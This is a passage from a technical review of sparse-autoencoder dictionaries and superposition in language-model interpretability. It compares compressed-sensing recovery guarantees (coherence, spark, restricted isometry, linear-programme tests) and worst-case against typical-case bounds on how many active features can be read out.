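Another experiment kept the feature directions random and trained only the readout, using $L^4$. With 100 neurons, the trained readout had 1.92 times the squared interference of the best linear readout, but its task loss was lower by a factor of 4.7. When the directions and readout were trained together, the readout's interference was only 2 percent above the minimum possible for the learned directions. Whether minimizing mean squared interference conflicts with doing the task well can therefore depend on the directions.

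### Running the comparison

The calculation needs only the decoder matrix and takes seconds. It rescales every column to length one, then computes $S = AA^\top$ and the leverages, and checks that the leverages add up to *d* before calculating the ratio. If the atoms span fewer than *d* dimensions, the dimension of their span replaces *d* and a pseudoinverse replaces $S^{-1}$.

The control applies the same calculation to *N* random vectors in the same *d* dimensions, drawn with independent normal entries and rescaled to length one. A few draws will show how much the control varies. The results should include both ratios, their difference and the lowest leverages. For a dictionary of 32,768 atoms in 2,048 dimensions, "1.185 against 1.0001" is more informative than "within 20 percent of the Welch bound" because it includes the control.

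Other controls can narrow down the source of a difference.

| Control | What it shares with the dictionary | What it helps rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random directions | Width and dimension | An effect of shape alone |
| Random directions with the activations' covariance | Also the overall spread of the activations | An effect of uneven variance |
| Autoencoder trained on a random copy of the model | Width, dimension, training recipe and text | An effect of autoencoder training |

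Borobia and colleagues would also have liked a random control with a ratio of exactly 1. When *N* is a multiple of *d*, you can build one by stacking *N*/*d* orthogonal bases, each rotated at random. Unlike copies of a single basis, these contain no duplicate directions.

Dead atoms, which the encoder never activates, can distort any score computed from the decoder alone. Suppose a dictionary contains the three directions at 120 degrees and a dead atom that points the same way as the first. The dead atom doesn't change the autoencoder's output, but it raises the ratio from 1 to 1.083. Korznikov and colleagues count an atom as dead if it is active on fewer than one token in a million, and found that only 0.1 percent of atoms were dead in their fully trained autoencoders. At that rate the effect is probably small. Released dictionaries, especially wide ones, may have more dead atoms, so when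 activations are available it is better to remove the dead atoms and match the control to the remaining width.

The evidence about the source of the excess is also limited, because it comes from one pair of models and the ten layers of SmolLM2 are not independent tests. Testing a second pair, from a larger model or a different family, would add more evidence than testing more layers of the same pair.

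Finally, the ratio does not depend on what the atoms mean. Rotating an entire dictionary leaves every leverage unchanged, though its atoms would no longer match anything in the model. Borobia and colleagues also do not compare the ratio with reconstruction quality or with the effects of editing activations. The experiments with frozen decoders suggest that any such link may be weak. Korznikov and colleagues tested how well the single most relevant atom could classify texts by properties such as sentiment or topic, and at one setting random and trained decoders both reached an accuracy of 0.70.

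## Calculating how many active features can provably be recovered

Several conditions from compressed sensing can be used to calculate how many features can be active together before an activation becomes ambiguous. We can't calculate this from the ratio to the Welch bound, because it adds up interference over a whole dictionary. The classical conditions assume that the activation is exactly a weighted sum of at most *k* atoms, and they cover every choice of atoms and strengths, including negative strengths.

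An activation is ambiguous if two different lists of strengths produce it, each with at most *k* nonzero entries. Subtracting one list from the other leaves at most 2*k* atoms whose weighted sum is zero. Conversely, if 2*k* atoms cancel in this way, moving half of them to the other side of the equation gives two lists that produce the same activation. Therefore, *k* active features can be uniquely recovered if and only if no 2*k* atoms can cancel.

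### Coherence and cumulative coherence

The quickest test uses the coherence μ, the largest absolute overlap between two atoms. Suppose *m* atoms cancel with weights $z_1, \dots, z_m$, and $z_1$ is the largest in absolute value. The inner product of their sum with $a_1$ is zero, so

$$|z_1| = \Big|\sum_{j=2}^{m} z_j \langle a_1, a_j\rangle\Big| \;\le\; (m-1)\,\mu\,|z_1|$$

and *m* must be at least 1 + 1/μ. If 2*k* is smaller than that, no 2*k* atoms can cancel. This gives the standard coherence test, which Lu (2026), in *A First Course in Sparse Optimization*, derives in a similar way:

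$$k < \tfrac12\left(1 + \tfrac1\mu\right)$$

For the three directions at 120 degrees, μ is 1/2, so the test certifies one active feature. In a dictionary of any size, a single pair of atoms with an overlap of 1/3 also limits the test to one active feature, because certifying two requires a coherence below 1/3.

Under the same condition, a simple algorithm called orthogonal matching pursuit finds the active features. It picks the atom with the largest absolute inner product with the activation, fits its strength, subtracts the result and repeats on the remainder, refitting all the chosen atoms each time. If the strongest active atom has strength *z*, its inner product with the activation is at least |*z*|(1 − (*k* − 1)μ) in absolute value, while that of an inactive atom is at most |*z*|*k*μ. The first bound is larger than the second exactly when *k* passes the coherence test, so the algorithm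 picks an active atom. The remainder is still a weighted sum of the same *k* atoms, so the argument applies again at the next step.

Coherence treats every overlap as if it were as large as the worst one. Cumulative coherence is less wasteful. For each atom, add up its *k* largest absolute overlaps with other atoms, and let $\mu_1(k)$ be the largest such total in the dictionary. Lu shows that *k* active features have a unique solution if

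$$\mu_1(k) + \mu_1(k-1) < 1$$

The two terms correspond to the two sides of the matching-pursuit argument, the interference on an inactive atom and on an active one.

Suppose one pair of atoms overlaps by 0.2 and all other pairs overlap by at most 0.05. The coherence test certifies only two active features, while the cumulative test certifies seven, since $\mu_1(7)$ is at most 0.5 and $\mu_1(6)$ is at most 0.45.

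Both tests take little computation. A dictionary of 4,096 atoms has about 8.4 million pairs, and a computer can find all their overlaps in seconds. The definition of cumulative coherence ranges over all sets of *k* atoms, but sorting each atom's overlaps is enough to compute it.

### Why no Pythia-sized dictionary can certify more than 15 features

The Welch bound limits how many active features the coherence test can certify. For 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, the coherence is at least 0.0325, so 1/μ is at most 30.74 and *k* must be less than 15.87. The test can therefore certify at most 15 active features for any dictionary of that shape, trained or designed. The cumulative coherence test has the same limit. Lu extends the Welch bound to show that $\mu_1(k)$ is at least *k* times the Welch value when *k* is below $\sqrt{N-1}$, which is about 64 here. For 16 features, $\mu_1(16) + \mu_1(15)$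 is therefore at least 31 × 0.0325, or 1.008, but the test requires a sum below 1.

The released Pythia-160m dictionaries use 64 active atoms per token. The smallest has a nominal width of 4,096, though Borobia and colleagues list 4,084 atoms for it. Its ceiling is also 15 active features, and the ceiling for the two wider ones is 14. Certifying 64 active features would require a coherence below 1/127. With 4,096 atoms, that takes at least 3,267 dimensions, about 80% of the number of atoms.

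Real dictionaries will usually fall well short of the ceiling. Under a normal approximation, 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions have a coherence of about 0.19, which guarantees recovery of up to three active features.

Recovery may still work with 16 active features, or with 64, because the proof covers the case in which every overlap is as large as the worst one and all the interference has the same sign. A typical overlap between random directions in 768 dimensions is about 0.036. If 63 other features are active at strength one, the proof has to allow for interference of at least 63 × 0.036, or 2.3, in the remaining feature's readout. If the overlaps have random signs, most of this cancels and the interference is typically about 0.29. Guarantees for most inputs, rather than every input, use that cancellation.

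### Spark

The spark of a dictionary is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of atoms. The solution is unique for every set of *k* active features if and only if the spark is greater than 2*k*. The triangle has a spark of 3. A dictionary made of several copies of one basis has a spark of only 2, because an atom and its copy are linearly dependent.

Any 769 directions in 768 dimensions are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most 769 and *k* is at most 384. Lu notes that directions drawn at random from a continuous distribution reach this maximum with probability one. For the earlier random dictionary of 4,096 atoms, coherence certifies only three active features, although solutions are unique up to 384. The low certificate is therefore due to the coherence test rather than the dictionary.

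That argument relies on the atoms being drawn at random, but training determines the atoms of a learned dictionary, so its spark has to be calculated, which is much harder. Checking 64 active features by brute force would mean testing all of the roughly $10^{246}$ sets of 128 atoms out of 4,096. Lu points out that computing the spark is at least as hard as finding the sparsest solution. A single set of atoms that cancel proves that the spark is low, but in general there is no comparably short proof that it is high.

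Spark also does not account for atoms that are nearly linearly dependent. Two atoms with an overlap of 0.9999 count as independent, but they differ by a vector of length only 0.014, so a small error in the activation could make a decoder choose the wrong one.

### The restricted isometry property

The restricted isometry property deals with near-cancellation. A dictionary *A* has this property at order *k* with constant δ, between 0 and 1, if

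$$(1-\delta)\,\|z\|^2 \;\le\; \|Az\|^2 \;\le\; (1+\delta)\,\|z\|^2$$

for every list of strengths *z* with at most *k* nonzero entries. In other words, the dictionary roughly preserves the length of sparse lists. Equivalently, the Gram matrix of any *k* atoms has all its eigenvalues between 1 − δ and 1 + δ. Any two directions of the triangle give eigenvalues of 1/2 and 3/2, so δ is 0.5 at order two.

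We can certify *k* active features by applying the property at order 2*k* to the difference between two lists. If δ is 0.5, the two activations are at least 0.71 times as far apart as the lists, so a small error in the activation cannot make two very different lists look the same. If δ is below a certain threshold, a practical method can also recover the list with an error at most proportional to the noise. It chooses the list with the smallest sum of absolute strengths among those that reproduce the activation to within the noise.

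Random dictionaries satisfy the property with high probability for *k* up to nearly a fixed fraction of *d*. Mendoza-Smith (2026) notes in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* that verifying it for a given matrix is NP-hard, so no known efficient method works for every matrix, and most researchers believe none exists. Coherence gives an upper bound on δ that is easy to compute. At order 2*k*, δ is at most (2*k* − 1)μ, and requiring this bound to be below 1 gives the coherence test again.

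The table compares the four conditions for 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions.

| Condition | What it guarantees | Largest *k* it could certify | Cost for a given dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Unique solution, which matching pursuit finds | 15 | Seconds |
| Cumulative coherence | The same | 15 | Seconds |
| Spark | Unique solution if the activation is exact | 384 | Infeasible in general |
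| Restricted isometry | Unique solution that tolerates noise | At most 384 | NP-hard |

### An exact test for on/off features

Shi and colleagues observe that recovery guarantees depend on the decoder, the distribution of feature strengths and the acceptable error, and that bounds that appear to conflict often differ in one of these. A narrower question can therefore be answered exactly with a reasonable amount of computation. Borobia and colleagues consider features that are either off or on at strength one, and ask whether a linear rule can detect one particular feature. Such a rule takes the inner product of the activation with a fixed vector and outputs "on" if the result exceeds a fixed threshold. It must be correct for every combination of at most *k* active features.

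If a linear rule gives the same answer for several activations, it also gives that answer for any weighted average of them. So no rule can work if some weighted average of activations with the feature on equals a weighted average of activations with the feature off. If no such pair of averages exists, a working rule does. Averaging on/off combinations produces strengths between 0 and 1 that add up to at most *k*, and every list of that kind is such an average. The smallest *k* at which feature *i* fails therefore comes from the following problem:

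$$\kappa_i = \min_{u,\,v}\; \max\Big(\sum_j v_j,\; 1 + \sum_j u_j\Big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad a_i + \sum_j u_j a_j = \sum_j v_j a_j$$

The sums run over the other atoms, and all $u_j$ and $v_j$ lie between 0 and 1. This is a linear programme, an optimization problem that standard software solves efficiently. Some linear rule detects the feature at a given *k* exactly when $\kappa_i$ is greater than *k*. A value of 7.4, for example, means that a rule exists for up to seven active features but not for eight.

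In the triangle, the only way to write $a_1$ in terms of the other two directions is $-a_2 - a_3$, so both *u*s are 1 and $\kappa_1$ is 3. A linear rule can therefore detect the feature when up to two features are active, one more than coherence certifies. The rule "first coordinate above 1/4" does this, and it still works if the activation is off by less than 0.25 in any direction.

When the constraints have no solution, a linear rule works for any number of active features. The first of the previous section's three atoms, (1, 0) and (1/4, ±√15/4), is an example. It equals twice the sum of the other two, but weights cannot exceed 1, so the constraints have no solution. The rule "first coordinate above 3/4" always detects this atom.

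The regular pentagon shows a failure without any identical activations. Number its directions in order around the circle. For each feature, κ is 1.618, so a linear rule works for one active feature and fails for two. Features 2 and 5 together produce 0.618 times $a_1$. The same point is a weighted average of three activations in which feature 1 is on:

| Active features | Weight in the average |
|---|---|
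| 1 | 0.528 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.236 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.236 |

Any linear rule that reports feature 1 as on in these three cases must also report it as on when only features 2 and 5 are active. These four combinations form a certificate of failure, because anyone with the dictionary can add up the directions and check the average without trusting the software that found them. In general, a certificate needs at most *d* + 2 combinations. The test rules out only linear detection. The 16 combinations with at most two active features all give different activations, so a nonlinear decoder could tell them apart.

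The result also depends on what is assumed about strengths. If an active feature could have any positive strength, a nearly inactive one would look like an absent one, and no rule could work reliably. Borobia and colleagues therefore also give a version for strengths between a minimum α and 1. This version depends on α but not on how the strengths are distributed within that range. For the triangle, κ becomes 1 + 2α, so a linear rule can no longer handle two active features when α is 0.5.

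This test is much easier than computing the spark because it concerns one feature and one simple kind of rule. Each feature needs a programme with 2(*N* − 1) + 1 variables and *d* equality constraints. Borobia and colleagues needed about 0.32 seconds per feature in 200 dimensions. A Pythia dictionary of 4,096 atoms would need 4,096 programmes, each with 8,191 variables.

### What the exact test shows for small networks

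Borobia and colleagues solved the programme for every feature of the small networks trained to output the ReLU of each input. The table gives each network's lowest κ, averaged over networks with twice as many features as neurons.

| Neurons *d* | Trained with $L^4$ | Random directions | Trained with $L^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.49 | 3.16 | 1.000 |
| 100 | 6.02 | 4.43 | 1.002 |
| 200 | 8.04 | 6.24 | 1.015 |
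| 400 | 10.51 | 8.91 | 1.065 |

With 400 neurons, a linear rule exists for every feature as long as no more than about ten features are active in the $L^4$ networks, or about eight with random directions. For random directions, a bound based on coherence guarantees this for only two active features, because 800 directions in 400 dimensions have a coherence of about 0.23. The exact test therefore raises the guaranteed number about fourfold for random directions, at least when features are either on or off.

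Training with $L^4$ helps at every size, but its advantage over random directions falls from 1.80 at 200 neurons to 1.60 at 400. The larger networks were trained for the same number of steps, so they may have been further from finished. Packing in more features lowers κ. At 200 neurons, it falls from 8.04 with 400 features to 5.62 with 800.

The $L^2$ networks do far worse. In all but the smallest, a linear rule exists for every feature when it is the only one active, but when two features are active at once, at least one feature has no such rule. This is again because some of these networks' weight vectors are very short.

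### Guaranteed failure in released decoders

Borobia and colleagues did not solve the linear programme for the 40 released matrices. They used leverage, which gives a quick upper limit on κ. An atom with leverage *h* is a weighted sum of the others with squared weights adding up to *h*/(1 − *h*). By Cauchy–Schwarz, the absolute weights add up to at most √(*N* − 1) times the square root of that. If *h* is at most 1/2, no weight exceeds 1, so these weights are allowed in the programme and

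$$\kappa_i \;\le\; 1 + \sqrt{\frac{(N-1)\,h_i}{1-h_i}}$$

Once *k* reaches the right side, no linear rule can detect the feature in every combination.

This limit also applies to dictionaries nobody has trained yet. Some atom always has a leverage no greater than the mean, *d*/*N*, and putting the mean into the formula gives exactly 1 plus the reciprocal of the Welch bound. For 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, the limit is 31.74, which is twice the level at which the coherence test stops giving a guarantee. Every dictionary of that shape therefore contains at least one feature that no linear rule can reliably detect when 32 or 64 on/off features are active. For Pythia's 64 active atoms, a guarantee that covers every feature and every combination is impossible for linear rules, though it remains possible for other decoders. An autoencoder that keeps the 64 largest coefficients is one of those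 other decoders, because its cutoff changes with the input.

Uneven leverage lowers the number of active features at which failure is guaranteed. If the lowest leverage in such a dictionary were a quarter of the mean, the formula would guarantee failure at 16 active features instead of 32. Among the 40 released matrices, guaranteed failure begins at 13 to 45 active features, in each case 4 to 40 fewer than for a random dictionary of the same shape.

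These numbers describe the worst case for one feature in each dictionary. The combination of active features that produces it may never occur in real text, so a linear rule could still be right on almost every input. Failure is certain at these numbers of active features, but it may start at lower ones. In one small network, the formula guaranteed failure at 11 active features, although the exact value was 4. The gap of 4 to 40 could therefore turn out to be larger or smaller if someone solved the linear programmes.

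The formula also does not reliably identify the feature that fails first. In networks with 400 neurons, the group of features with the lowest leverage included that feature in all ten untrained networks but in only two of ten trained with $L^4$. Examining the weakest features of a trained dictionary therefore calls for solving the programme for more than just the atoms with low leverage.

### Designing a dictionary around a theorem

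The dictionary can also be restricted before training so that a guarantee can apply afterwards, as in Mendoza-Smith's expander sparse autoencoders. Each atom gets *q* randomly chosen coordinates out of *d*, and all its other entries stay at zero. Training adjusts the values at those *q* coordinates but cannot change which coordinates are used. The encoder uses the same directions as the decoder and keeps the *k* largest coefficients.

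The guarantee depends on how little the atoms' coordinates coincide. The pattern is an expander if every set of at most 2*k* atoms touches at least (1 − ε)*q* different coordinates per atom, where ε is a small number. It also depends on how evenly each atom spreads its length over its coordinates. Let β be √*q* times the largest absolute entry in the dictionary, which is 1 if all the entries have equal size and at most √*q*. Mendoza-Smith proves that *k* active features always have a unique solution if

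$$2\beta^2\varepsilon < 1$$

In an expander, most of the coordinates used by any small set of atoms belong to only one atom in the set, so no other atom can cancel the entries there. A set of atoms can cancel only if enough of their length sits on shared coordinates. Expansion limits the number of shared coordinates, and evenness prevents the atoms from concentrating their length on them.

Measuring β is easy, but certifying ε for a given pattern is NP-hard. A probability argument still applies here after training, because the pattern stays as random as it was at the start. If the atoms are even enough and *q* is greater than 2β², random patterns satisfy the condition with high probability when *k* is a sufficiently small share of *d*. The certified number of active features can then grow in proportion to the dimension, whereas the coherence bound allows it to grow only with the square root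 of the dimension.

Mendoza-Smith presents the theorem as a motivation for the design and does not claim that it covers the dictionaries in the experiments. A short count shows that it cannot cover the main one, which has 4,096 atoms in 512 dimensions, with 64 active. Since β is at least 1, ε must be below 1/2. With *q* = 7 coordinates per atom, any 128 atoms would then have to touch more than 448 coordinates. But a randomly chosen set of 448 coordinates contains all seven coordinates of about 1,600 atoms on average, so there are always 128 atoms that touch no more than 448. Similar counts rule out every other value of *q*.

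Guaranteeing that matching pursuit finds the solution requires a still stronger condition, β²ε(2*k* + 1) < 1, for an expander that covers sets of up to *k* + 1 atoms. If two atoms share even one coordinate, ε is at least 1/(2*q*), and some pair must share one when there are more atoms than dimensions. The theorem can therefore certify at most *q* − 1 active features, which is six if each atom has seven coordinates.

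The restriction also makes reconstruction worse. Mendoza-Smith measured this by replacing a language model's activations with their reconstructions and comparing the loss with the loss after setting the activations to zero. A score of 1 means that the reconstruction works as well as the original. On Qwen2.5-3B, an expander autoencoder with seven coordinates per atom scored 84 percent as high as an ordinary autoencoder, with 293 times fewer learned values in the decoder. On Pythia-70M, using more coordinates per atom brought the reconstruction quality closer to that of an ordinary autoencoder. Some of the drop in quality occurs because the encoder chooses all its atoms in one step. Running matching pursuit on the same dictionary recovers part of the lost quality but takes more computation.

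## Choosing between guarantees for every input and for most inputs

Two correct theorems on linear readout give different dimensions because they guarantee different things. Garg and colleagues prove that the dimension must grow nearly as fast as $k^2$ to cover every set of *k* active features. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, proves that *k* times a logarithm is enough to cover one set fixed before the dictionary is drawn at random. In a third kind of theorem, the dictionary is given and the active features are random.

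The table shows how the dimension grows in each case, leaving out constants.

| Decoder | Every set of *k* features | One fixed set, random dictionary | Random set, suitable given dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed linear map | nearly $k^2$ | $k \log N$ | $k \log N$ |
| Linear map with a threshold or ReLU | nearly $k^2$ | $k \log N$ | $k \log N$ |
| Sparse optimization | $k \log(N/k)$, suitable dictionary | no more than that | no more than that |

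The threshold does not affect the growth rate. Linear decoders need far fewer dimensions if the guarantee only has to hold for most inputs, because interference usually cancels. If *k* active features each contribute an overlap of about $1/\sqrt d$ with random signs, the total is about $\sqrt{k/d}$, which stays small if the number of dimensions *d* grows in proportion to *k*. If all the signs agree, the total is $k/\sqrt d$, and *d* must grow in proportion to $k^2$ to keep it small.

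### A single linear readout for every input

Garg and colleagues consider *N* features with strengths between −1 and 1, at most *k* of which are nonzero. Each feature has a direction and a readout vector, which may differ, and every readout must be within ε of its feature's true strength on every such input. They show that a dimension of order $k^2\log N$ is enough for a fixed ε, and that one of order $\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac{N}{k}$ is necessary.

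To prove that the first dimension is enough, they use random directions whose entries are all $\pm 1/\sqrt d$, and read each feature with its own direction. The chance that a given pair overlaps by more than μ is at most $2e^{-d\mu^2/2}$. Adding this up over all pairs shows that every overlap is below μ, except with probability *q*, if

$$d \ge \frac{2}{\mu^2}\left(2\ln N + \ln\frac1q\right)$$

With *k* active features the interference is then below *k*μ, so setting μ = ε/*k* finishes the proof and produces the factor $k^2$.

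The other direction is harder to prove because the proof must rule out every choice of feature directions and readouts. As before, let *R* be the matrix of all readouts of all features. Its rank is at most *d*, and its diagonal entries are within ε of 1.

1. By a theorem of Noga Alon, a matrix with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have high rank. If *d* is too small, *R* therefore has an entry above ε/*k* off the diagonal. The same holds for the part of *R* that belongs to any group of $N/(4k+1)$ features, so every such group contains an interfering pair.
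2. Connect two features whenever one interferes with the other by more than ε/*k*. Turán's theorem implies that a graph with a connection inside every group of that size has at least 2*kN* connections.
3. Each connection comes from at least one large entry of *R*, and *R* has *N* rows. Some readout therefore picks up more than ε/*k* from at least 2*k* other features.
4. At least *k* of those contributions have the same sign. Activating these *k* features at full strength puts more than ε of interference into a readout that should be zero.

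The last step also shows how narrow the failure can be, since the proof needs only one bad combination for one feature.

Garg and colleagues extend the lower bound to the case where features are either on or off and a linear rule only has to classify which, using a separate threshold for each feature. Adding a bias and a ReLU does no better, because the output is positive exactly when the linear part passes a threshold.

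A dictionary can have large overlaps and still allow accurate linear readout. For example, $a_1 = (1, 0)$ and $a_2 = (0.8, 0.6)$ overlap by 0.8, but the readouts $(1, -4/3)$ and $(0, 5/3)$ recover both feature strengths exactly, since each is perpendicular to the other feature's direction. Garg and colleagues construct large dictionaries in which all the feature directions nearly coincide, all the readouts nearly coincide, and each feature is almost perpendicular to its own readout. This requires long vectors, because if all directions and readouts have length close to 1 and the tolerance for readout error is small, each readout must lie close to its feature's direction and different features must be nearly perpendicular. Long readouts can also amplify errors. In the two-feature example both readouts have length 5/3, so an error in the activation can grow by up to two thirds.

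### What sparse optimization gains

Basis pursuit, the standard sparse-optimization decoder, picks the list of feature strengths with the smallest sum of absolute values among those that reproduce the activation. Because it fits all the strengths together, it can attribute a shared component to the right features instead of counting it in every readout. With a suitable dictionary, such as one that satisfies the restricted isometry property, it exactly recovers every list with *k* nonzero strengths from an activation with on the order of $k\log(N/k)$ dimensions.

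The guarantee requires a separate optimization for each activation, and it depends on a property of the dictionary that nobody knows how to verify efficiently. We can also infer little from it about what the network's next layer can use, because that layer starts with a linear map. Transformers can implement iterative decoders over several layers, but Vompa states that nobody knows to what extent language models do so.

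More elaborate decoding has had mixed results on real activations. Vompa trained autoencoders with 32 active atoms on activations from the image model CLIP and the language model Qwen3-4B. One version chose its atoms in a single step, another refined that choice repeatedly, and a third used matching pursuit.

| Encoder | Variance explained, CLIP | Increase in loss, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Single step | 70.0% | 0.100 |
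| 4 refinements | 75.1% | 0.098 |
| 16 refinements | 75.8% | 0.132 |
| Matching pursuit, 32 steps | 76.2% | 0.041 |

The last column is the rise in the language model's loss when the reconstruction replaces the original activation. Sixteen refinements made this rise larger, while matching pursuit cut it by more than half. Vompa attributes this to a few very large strengths in the language model, which matching pursuit can subtract first. But each autoencoder learned its own dictionary, so the table does not isolate the effect of the decoder.

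Vompa places standard autoencoders, including those that keep only the *k* largest coefficients, in the linear regime. I think this goes further than the theorem of Garg and colleagues, which covers a fixed activation function applied to each feature separately. With a top-*k* cutoff, whether a coefficient is kept depends on all the others.

### One set fixed before drawing the dictionary

The fixed-set theorem assumes that the feature directions are independent and uniformly distributed over the unit sphere. The set of active features may be any set of size *k* chosen without looking at the dictionary. Strengths are at most 1 in absolute value and independent of the directions. Each feature is read with its own direction. The activation may contain noise that is independent of everything else.

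Under these assumptions every overlap has mean zero and variance 1/*d*, so the interference on a feature has a variance of at most *k*/*d*. Vompa shows that it exceeds ε with probability at most $2e^{-d\varepsilon^2/(2k)}$. Adding this up over *N* features gives an overall failure probability of at most *q*, without noise, if

$$d \ge \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2N}{q}$$

Reserving half of the tolerance for noise halves the ε available for interference and makes the required dimension four times as large.

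The probability *q* refers to the random draw of the dictionary. A trained dictionary is fixed, so a given set at given strengths either works or fails. If the theorem gives a failure probability of 1 percent for each fixed set, the probability is also 1 percent on average over random dictionaries and random sets together. At least 90 percent of random dictionaries therefore fail on fewer than 10 percent of sets. This may not hold for a trained dictionary, which need not resemble most random ones.

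The factor $k^2$ follows from the same formula. To cover every set of *k* features, the failure probability must stay small when summed over all such sets, and the logarithm of their number is roughly *k* ln(*N*/*k*). Substituting this for the logarithm in the formula adds another factor of *k*.

Vompa checked a normal approximation to these failure rates with 40,000 simulated trials for each combination of sizes, up to 4,096 features in 64 to 512 dimensions. The approximation matched the simulations more closely as failures became rarer. Because the simulated dictionaries were also random, the experiment supports the arithmetic but doesn't test whether trained dictionaries satisfy the assumptions.

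### A given dictionary and random active features

Ivanitskiy and colleagues keep the dictionary fixed and randomize the input. Each feature is independently active with probability *p*, always at strength one, so the expected number of active features is *k* = *pN*. The decoder reads each feature with its own direction, adds a bias and applies a ReLU. It succeeds if the active features, and no others, come out positive.

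They choose the bias so that, for unit-length directions, the value before the ReLU is

$$\left(x_i - \tfrac12\right) + \sum_{j\neq i}\langle a_i, a_j\rangle\,(x_j - p)$$

where $x_i$ is 1 if the feature is on and 0 otherwise. The decoder is right whenever the sum is smaller than 1/2 in absolute value for every feature. If the dictionary is a tight frame, the sum has a variance of at most *k*/*d*. A standard tail inequality then shows that all *N* features come out right with probability at least 1 − *q* if

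$$k \le d\left(\frac{1}{8\ln(2N/q)} - \frac{\mu}{6}\right)$$

where μ is the coherence. For low coherence and a fixed failure probability, the expected number of active features can therefore be of order *d*/log *N*.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues give an exact test of whether the same decoder can work for every set of *k* on/off features. For each feature, the test adds the *k* largest positive overlaps to the absolute values of the *k* − 1 most negative ones. Suitable biases exist if and only if this total is below 1 for every feature. Positive overlaps count because they can make an absent feature look present, and negative ones because they can hide a present feature. The three directions at 120 degrees have no positive overlaps, and their negative overlaps each have size 1/2, so the test correctly allows two active features.

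In an equiangular tight frame with more than *d* + 1 directions, positive and negative overlaps are balanced enough that this limit is about half of 1/μ, and therefore of order $\sqrt d$. A figure in their paper shows how different guarantees for every input and for most inputs can be. It uses 50 directions in 25 dimensions, where 1/μ is 7 and the worst-case limit is three active features. The input shown has six active features, and the decoder finds all of them and reports no inactive ones.

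### An example with 4,096 dimensions and 65,536 features

With constants included, the worst-case guarantee at this size allows a layer more active features than the typical-case guarantee does. The scaling terms alone give the opposite order, since $\sqrt d$ for the worst case is 64 and *d*/ln *N* for the typical case is about 369.

For random sets, requiring the interference to stay below 1/2 introduces a factor of 8, which reduces the number of active features from 369 to 46. Allowing a failure probability of 1 percent changes the logarithm from ln *N*, or 11.1, to ln(2*N*/0.01), or 16.4, which reduces the number to 31. The coherence term subtracts another 10, even when the coherence is at the Welch minimum of 0.0151, so the theorem guarantees only about 21 active features on average.

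At the Welch minimum, 1/μ is 66.1, and the worst-case formula for equiangular tight frames gives 33 active features. No such frame exists at this size, because 1/μ would have to be an odd integer, so 33 is only a guide to what an excellent arrangement might achieve. In that ideal case, the worst-case theorem covers more active features than the random-set theorem, and does so without exceptions. With 16 features per dimension and a 1 percent failure probability, the random-set formula covers more active features than the worst-case formula only above about 8,600 dimensions.

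The table lists the guarantees for this size. Linear readouts must be within 1/2 of the feature's true strength, and ReLU readouts must correctly identify which features are on. Where a guarantee allows a failure probability, it is 1 percent, or 10 percent for the Gaussian dictionary.

| Scope and decoder | Dictionary | Active features guaranteed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every set, linear | Random signs | 4 | Garg and colleagues |
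| Every set, ReLU | Random Gaussian | 3 | Ivanitskiy and colleagues |
| Every set, ReLU | Ideal equiangular | 33 | Ivanitskiy and colleagues |
| One fixed set, linear | Random, uniform | 31 | Vompa |
| Random set, ReLU | Ideal tight, lowest coherence | 21 on average | Ivanitskiy and colleagues |

Comparing rows with different dictionaries can be misleading, since 33 and 31 are close but only 33 applies to every set. For random dictionaries, adding up Vompa's failure probability over all sets and signs guarantees six active features, while the guarantee for one fixed set is 31. Under a normal approximation, the exact ReLU test would allow about seven for every set and 37 for one fixed set. The bounds are therefore reasonably close to what random dictionaries can do, and most of the difference between six and 31 comes from covering every set instead of one.

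The random-set theorem of Ivanitskiy and colleagues gives no guarantee for a dictionary of 65,536 random directions in 4,096 dimensions. Its bound is negative when the coherence exceeds 0.046, and this dictionary has a coherence of about 0.097. Their decoder may still work on most sets of features, but the theorem can't guarantee this from the coherence alone.

The error criterion matters as much as the scope. If the ReLU readout must return strengths within 1/2 of the truth, instead of just finding the active features, the guarantee for random sets falls from 21 active features to fewer than three. If the readout has to be right about only one feature instead of all 65,536, the factor *N* drops out of Vompa's formula and the number of active features rises from 31 to 96.

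The lower bound of Garg and colleagues gives no number here because its constant is unspecified. Its condition relating ε, *k* and *N* also limits the theorem to at most 14 active features at this size and a tolerance of 1/2. The leverage limit of Borobia and colleagues shows that every dictionary of this shape has some on/off feature that no linear rule can read correctly on every input once 68 features may be active.

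For sparse optimization, setting *k* ln(*N*/*k*) equal to 4,096 gives about 970 active features. This figure also omits a constant, and the preceding examples show how much that omission can change the result.

### What the weaker guarantees leave out

A guarantee for a fixed set, unlike one for every set, does not protect against combinations for which the dictionary happens to work badly. There are about $10^{115}$ sets of 31 features, so a failure rate of 1 percent still leaves about $10^{113}$ bad ones. The guarantee also requires the set to be chosen before seeing the directions. Training violates the spirit of this condition, because it adjusts the directions to the combinations that occur in the data.

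The main weakness of guarantees for random sets of active features is that features in text do not occur independently. Suppose a feature has an overlap of 0.05 with each of twelve others, and all twelve are active in texts about tax law. Together they add 0.6 to its readout, enough for a false alarm at a threshold of 1/2. If features were independent and 31 of 65,536 were active on average, all twelve would be active together with a probability of about $10^{-40}$, but in a collection of tax documents this could happen on every page. Learned dictionaries may well contain such groups, so it is worth checking for them in real activations.

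Correlation between features can also help a decoder. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which often occur together and may have similar directions, so that each strengthens the other's readout. This doesn't happen with an unusual combination such as "Christmas in July". So a decoder can do well on average because of correlations, yet fail when familiar features appear in a new combination.

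Rare inputs are the other difficulty. At a failure rate of 1 percent, a million tokens would produce about 10,000 failures, and the guarantee allows these to be the tokens of interest. Lowering the rate reduces the number of active features covered only moderately, because the guarantee depends on the rate through a logarithm. In the example, going from 1 percent to one in a billion reduces the fixed-set guarantee from 31 active features to 15. But the one in a billion is a probability within the model of random directions. If there is a 1 percent chance that this model is wrong in a way that matters, lowering the rate that far adds very little assurance.

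A guarantee for every set of active features still covers only sets of at most *k* features, and it assumes that the activation is the sum of those features with at most a stated amount of error. It can also be much too pessimistic. The exact limit of Borobia and colleagues stays the same even if a bad combination becomes a million times rarer, as long as it remains possible. They leave for future work a version that allows a small share of failures.

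### Which guarantee suits which use

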